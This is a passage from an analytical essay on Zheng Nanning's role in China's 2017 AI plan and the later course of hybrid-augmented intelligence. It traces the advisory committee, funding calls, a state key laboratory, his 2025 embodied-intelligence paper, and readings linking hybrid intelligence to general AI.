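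More likely, both texts drew on the academy's AI 2.0 study. The academy helped fund Zheng's paper, which the journal appears to have published as part of a coordinated set. Together with the January special issue, it gave one volume of the journal a paper on each of the five directions. The academy's topic groups seem to have been writing up their work as articles while the committee used it to draft the plan.

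A common source weakens the claim that the drafters relied on Zheng's published paper. But Zheng led the study's group on hybrid intelligence, so if the list came from that group's work, the ideas still reached the plan through people he directed. The case for his influence therefore depends much more on where the study got its list than on when the paper was published.

Comparing the other four papers with the plan would test this explanation. If they match the plan's passages on their subjects as closely as the hybrid paper does, each topic group probably supplied the text for its own direction, and Zheng did what the other leaders did. If only the hybrid passage matches its paper that closely, his group may have had an unusually direct part in the drafting.

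The evidence that Zheng influenced the choice of hybrid-augmented intelligence as a direction is weaker. Pan published the name before Zheng did, and Zheng's group cited Pan's article. All five of Pan's directions entered the plan, including the four that Zheng did not lead. Hybrid-augmented intelligence would therefore probably have been in the plan under another topic leader, though perhaps with a narrower definition and a different list of theories.

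The plan's terminology also suggests that more than one person worked on the text. Besides "hybrid-augmented intelligence" (混合增强智能), it uses "human-machine collaborative augmented intelligence" (人机协同增强智能), "human-machine hybrid intelligence" (人机混合智能) and "hybrid intelligence" (混合智能). This variation is what one would expect if several people had combined material from different groups without making the terms uniform, though a single author can also be inconsistent, especially in a long document.

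In his talk, which is the closest thing to an insider's account, Wu identifies the leaders of the topic groups but not who wrote which passages of the plan. Zheng was the paper's first and corresponding author, which normally indicates a leading role, but any of the seven co-authors who were his colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong could have drafted its list of theories. He also had a deputy on the academy's topic group, Xu Yangsheng, who was not an author of the paper. The shared wording is therefore better evidence that the group Zheng led influenced the plan than that he wrote any sentence of it himself.

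## Zheng's advisory work, research programmes and later views, from November 2017 to 2026

After November 2017, Zheng advised on carrying out the plan, and his university began hosting a national laboratory for hybrid-augmented intelligence. His policy work later moved towards robots. A strategy paper he led in 2025 does not use the term "hybrid-augmented intelligence", and neither does the "AI Plus" policy the State Council issued that summer.

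### The Strategic Advisory Committee

On 15 November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology held a meeting to start work under the plan. According to CSET, the meeting produced two new bodies. The Promotion Office consisted of representatives from 15 ministries and commissions. The Strategic Advisory Committee was to advise the government on "major deployments" in AI.

Pan headed the 27-member committee. Zheng was one of 16 other academicians, and the remaining ten members were five people from industry and five researchers and professors. All six topic leaders from the academy's AI 2.0 study received seats, so Zheng's appointment looks like part of a decision to keep the academy's team together and doesn't suggest that he had more influence than the other leaders. Because the committee was formed after the plan, his seat is evidence that he had a part in carrying it out, not in drafting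 it.

Little is known about what the committee did. CSET found Chinese media reports of only one other event that all the members attended, a work conference of the Promotion Office on 15 February 2019. Members may also have given advice in writing or in small groups. Min Wanli, one of the industry members, told a business newspaper in 2017 that the committee would give the government strategic guidance, particularly on the AI industry. CSET's summary attributes no specific recommendation to Zheng.

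He also advised through the 2018 review he wrote with Wu, Yang and colleagues, which came out of a National Natural Science Foundation forum and gave a five-year outlook. Its three main subjects were brain-inspired computing, the foundations of AI, and intelligent process manufacturing, and did not include hybrid-augmented intelligence.

### Research funding under the plan

The foundation had already offered money for hybrid intelligence in August 2017, a month after the plan's release, when it invited proposals for 25 AI projects in ten areas, one of which was "new methods of human-machine hybrid intelligence". The source is *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, a 2021 article by Hannas and Chang, two analysts at CSET.

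The 2030 AI major project was the plan's own funding programme. A consultation draft of its first call, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, proposed three years of work on basic theory, core technologies, and chips and systems. The theory part had seven topics, each allowing one or two projects.

In 2020 the programme still used the plan's five directions as its overall framework. In that year's call, the Ministry of Science and Technology offered about 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks. For each yuan of state funding, applicants had to add at least two yuan of their own in key technologies and applications, and at least one in chips. The ministry did not divide the budget by direction, so the share for hybrid-augmented intelligence is unknown.

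Four of the tasks come close to ideas in Zheng's 2017 paper:

- **Cognitive computing.** Researchers were to study intuitive reasoning, causal analysis, common sense and adversarial learning, and to test the results in at least one kind of AI, such as hybrid-augmented or autonomous intelligence.
- **Shared driving.** A human driver and an automated system would share control of a car. The teams had to measure how well the system predicted the driver's intentions and how it assigned control in an emergency. Drivers also had to rate the system's predictability, and their satisfaction with it, at 8 out of 10 or higher.
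- **Online education.** Virtual tutors and assistants would work with human teachers. The ministry wanted an evaluation covering at least ten subjects, 20 schools and roughly 10,000 students.
- **Cancer imaging.** Researchers were to model the uncertainty in the machine's reasoning and use it to improve the division of labour between doctor and machine.

The cancer task most closely resembles Zheng's referral cycle, though the ministry named no source for the idea. The plan put intuitive reasoning and causal models under hybrid-augmented intelligence. The cognitive-computing task in the 2020 call moved them to a general theory of cognition, with hybrid systems as only one of the places where researchers could try them out.

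One project under the programme, "Theory and methods of human-in-the-loop hybrid-augmented intelligence" (人在回路的混合增强智能理论与方法, number 2018AAA0101400), took its name from Zheng's first form. Guo Yuzhu, an associate professor at Beihang University, lists it among his projects, with a starting date of 1 January 2020. Judging by its number, it probably belonged to the 2018 call, although the draft of that call had expected projects to end in 2020. Guo does not name the leader. Zheng would have been an obvious candidate, but any team could have used his paper to apply, and there is no confirmation that he led the project.

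### The State Key Laboratory

Research on hybrid intelligence also gained a permanent institution, the State Key Laboratory of Human-Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence (人机混合增强智能全国重点实验室). *Recent advances and future prospects in brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) places it in Zheng's institute at Xi'an Jiaotong. In 2017 Zheng and his colleagues at the institute listed a different national laboratory, for visual information processing, as their second affiliation, so the hybrid intelligence laboratory probably opened, or took its present name, after the plan came out.

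At least two of Zheng's co-authors work at the laboratory. Chen Badong, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, lists it as his affiliation. Sun Hongbin, a co-author of Zheng's 2025 paper, is a deputy director there, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University. Since 2025 Sun has also been an expert in the group that prepares guidelines for the new-generation AI major project, which funds the laboratory's field.

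Zheng's own post in the laboratory is unconfirmed. In 2025 he listed only the institute as his affiliation, and his profile at Xi'an Jiaotong University does not mention the laboratory. But the profile is weak evidence because it is out of date. It still lists him as president of the Chinese Association of Automation, while the association's January 2026 newsletter names Yang Mengfei as president.

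Some of the laboratory's research belongs to the cognitive-computing form. Yang and colleagues, two of whom work there, reviewed neural networks and chips modelled on the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. They want machines that keep learning while using little energy, and describe general AI, which would have the broad abilities of a person, as a long-term goal.

The clearest later use of the 2017 scheme is in the 2026 book chapter *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence*, which divides the subject into human-in-the-loop and "brain-inspired" forms and presents the whole as an "ultimate trustworthy" approach to AI. That claim is easier to defend for the first form, because resembling a brain does not by itself make a machine trustworthy. Xi'an Jiaotong's catalogue entry lists the authors' universities but not their names, so the chapter cannot be treated as a statement of Zheng's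 views.

### Zheng's 2025 paper on embodied intelligence

Zheng's latest known statement on the direction of AI is about embodied intelligence, in which a machine learns by acting on the physical world through a body such as a robot or vehicle. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that systems trained on fixed datasets adapt poorly to a changing world. A robot can try something, observe the result and adjust. The paper came out of a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project on strategy for generative AI and embodied intelligence, so it was advice to the government as well as a survey.

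They describe a system that works roughly as follows:

1. A person states a task in words or pictures.
2. A large model interprets the task and decides what to do.
3. The robot observes its surroundings.
4. An internal model predicts what an action would lead to.
5. The robot acts, and the system learns from the result.

In the 2017 cycle, a person intervened when the machine's confidence in its answer was low. Here the person gives the instruction at the start, and no later step includes a human check.

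Large models are central to this design. Zheng and colleagues called combining them with embodied intelligence "one of the effective ways" (有效途径之一) towards general AI. They thought existing models were too narrow because they didn't connect information closely enough to physical action. They proposed a model that joins information from the senses, reasoning about that information, and action in the physical world. They described this kind of model as still evolving and reported no experiment comparing it with the alternatives.

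The 2017 and 2025 papers differ in several ways:

| | 2017 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for machines | To learn and think like people | To think and act like people |
| Main weakness of existing AI | It cannot cope with many open-ended human problems | It learns from static data and adapts poorly to the physical world |
| Remedy | Add a person or a model of human cognition | Add a body, a model of the world and large generative models |
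| Main role of people | To judge uncertain cases | To set tasks and work alongside robots |
| Main answer to unreliable behaviour | Human judgement | Causal reasoning and models that people can interpret |

Some of Zheng's older ideas remain. Causal reasoning is one of the four parts of the new framework, along with world models, generative AI and representation learning, which turns raw data into useful features. The 2025 paper cites the 2017 one on the limits of existing learning methods rather than on hybrid intelligence. The biggest omission is the claim that no machine, however intelligent, can completely replace people. Zheng did not retract it, and a paper about robots has less reason to discuss it. Still, he and his co-authors wrote about general AI as a goal without saying that people would have to remain part of the system.

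Zheng and his colleagues worried about control, because a large model is a "black box" whose decisions are hard to explain, and an unexpected decision by a robot can have physical consequences. They attributed the problem to how poorly the models represent the causal links between perception, knowledge and behaviour. They called causal reasoning, supported by knowledge of the world, a key precondition for safe operation, and recommended aligning models with human values so that their output meets ethical standards.

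Better causal reasoning would help a robot predict that pulling on a tablecloth will break the glasses. But it would not by itself make the robot try to avoid breaking them, or let a person stop it in time. The 2017 design at least included a rule for when a person should step in. The 2025 paper has no comparable rule, although it mentions human correction as a way to help robots move from simulated training to the real world.

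The policy advice is mostly about China's research system. Zheng and his co-authors wanted a national innovation centre for embodied intelligence, a larger role for national laboratories, shared computing power and data, and a Chinese open-source platform to reduce dependence on GitHub, the American site where programmers share code. They also asked for stable, long-term funding of basic research. They thought officials too often judged such research by its commercial results, and that some industrial projects had small budgets but were expected to produce quick returns.

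That criticism is more persuasive than some of the paper's market figures. Zheng and colleagues cited forecasts that the world markets for industrial robots and for humanoid robots would each pass $50 billion in 2025. The forecast for humanoids is implausible, since they also reported that a leading Chinese manufacturer had begun mass-producing them only in 2024.

The push for embodied intelligence was already well under way when Zheng joined it. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, trace official support for it back to at least 2023, when Beijing's city government named it as a path to explore. The premier's annual report on the government's work first included it in March 2025. The academy's consulting project has a 2024 number, so the academy began studying it before that report but after the first official measures. Zheng may have strengthened the case for it,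 but the dates give no reason to think that he started the push.

### Human-machine collaboration in the "AI Plus" policy

In August 2025 the State Council issued *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* ("Opinions on deeply implementing the 'AI Plus' initiative"), a policy for spreading AI through the economy and public services. It set adoption targets for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

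The policy uses the broad term "human-machine collaboration" (人机协同) four times, applying it to the economy as a whole, research in the humanities and social sciences, the organisation of companies, and teaching. It also uses "human-machine symbiosis" (人机共生) once, about running society. It does not mention hybrid-augmented intelligence.

This is weak evidence that the government had abandoned the direction. The policy does not name the other four directions of 2017 either, because it is mainly about using AI and leaves most of the research agenda open. Its short passage on basic research supports exploring several technical paths, which could include hybrid systems. The change of vocabulary still matters for Zheng's ideas, because "collaboration" can describe any worker who uses an AI tool, whereas his human-in-the-loop form specified what the machine should do in uncertain cases. The State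 Council asked for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable and warned about black boxes and false outputs, but it did not require a person to judge uncertain cases.

### Hybrid intelligence as a route to general AI

Hannas and Chang read the 2017 plan as a state programme to "merge" human and artificial intelligence, using brain-inspired AI, maps of the brain's connections, and links between brains and computers. This is very different from seeing hybrid intelligence as a way to keep people in charge. They thought this research might lead to general AI, though probably not within five years of their 2021 article.

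The plan's entries on brain-machine coordination and brain-inspired computing give them some support, but their translation makes the plan sound more radical than it is. The Chinese word 混合 usually means "mixed" or "hybrid", which can describe a doctor checking a computer's uncertain diagnoses without implying that the two have merged. They also cite a survey in which 74% of Chinese AI scientists expected brain-inspired AI to lead to general AI, but that result doesn't show what the scientists thought of human-in-the-loop systems.

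Zheng plays only a small part in Hannas and Chang's argument. They quote several Chinese scientists on general AI, but they cite Zheng for his view that China would need another five to ten years to reach world level in basic theory and algorithms. He still held much of that view in 2025, when he and his co-authors saw large gaps in both.

His 2017 paper only partly fits their reading. The cognitive-computing form fits it, but the human-in-the-loop form does not require neuroscience, and the paper's claim that machines could never completely replace people is hard to reconcile with a plan to build a machine that matches people at everything.

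Better evidence for a link between hybrid intelligence and general AI comes from Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice minister of science. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2024 he said China should pursue general AI in several ways, including human-machine hybrid intelligence. The Zheng it quotes on the flaws of large models is Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, not Zheng Nanning. A Chinese review from October 2025, *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, likewise treats the fusion of human and machine intelligence as a stage between weak and strong AI. If it is only a stage, people may eventually no longer be part of the system, which Zheng Nanning's 2017 argument ruled out.

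His 2025 paper is closer to what the US analysts describe, because it names general AI as a goal. But it pursues that goal mainly through large models and robots that learn from experience, with comparisons to the brain as support. It matches the account in *China's Embodied AI* better than the earlier account of merging brains and machines, although the later report does not profile Zheng.

Specialists in human-computer interaction drew nearly the opposite lesson from the 2017 paper. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) cites it in support of "human-controlled AI", in which people and machines contribute their different strengths and people make the final decisions. The two readings emphasise different parts of Zheng's definition, which included both AI with a person in the loop and AI that imitates human thought. He had not said which should prevail if a machine that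 imitated human thought no longer needed a person in the loop.
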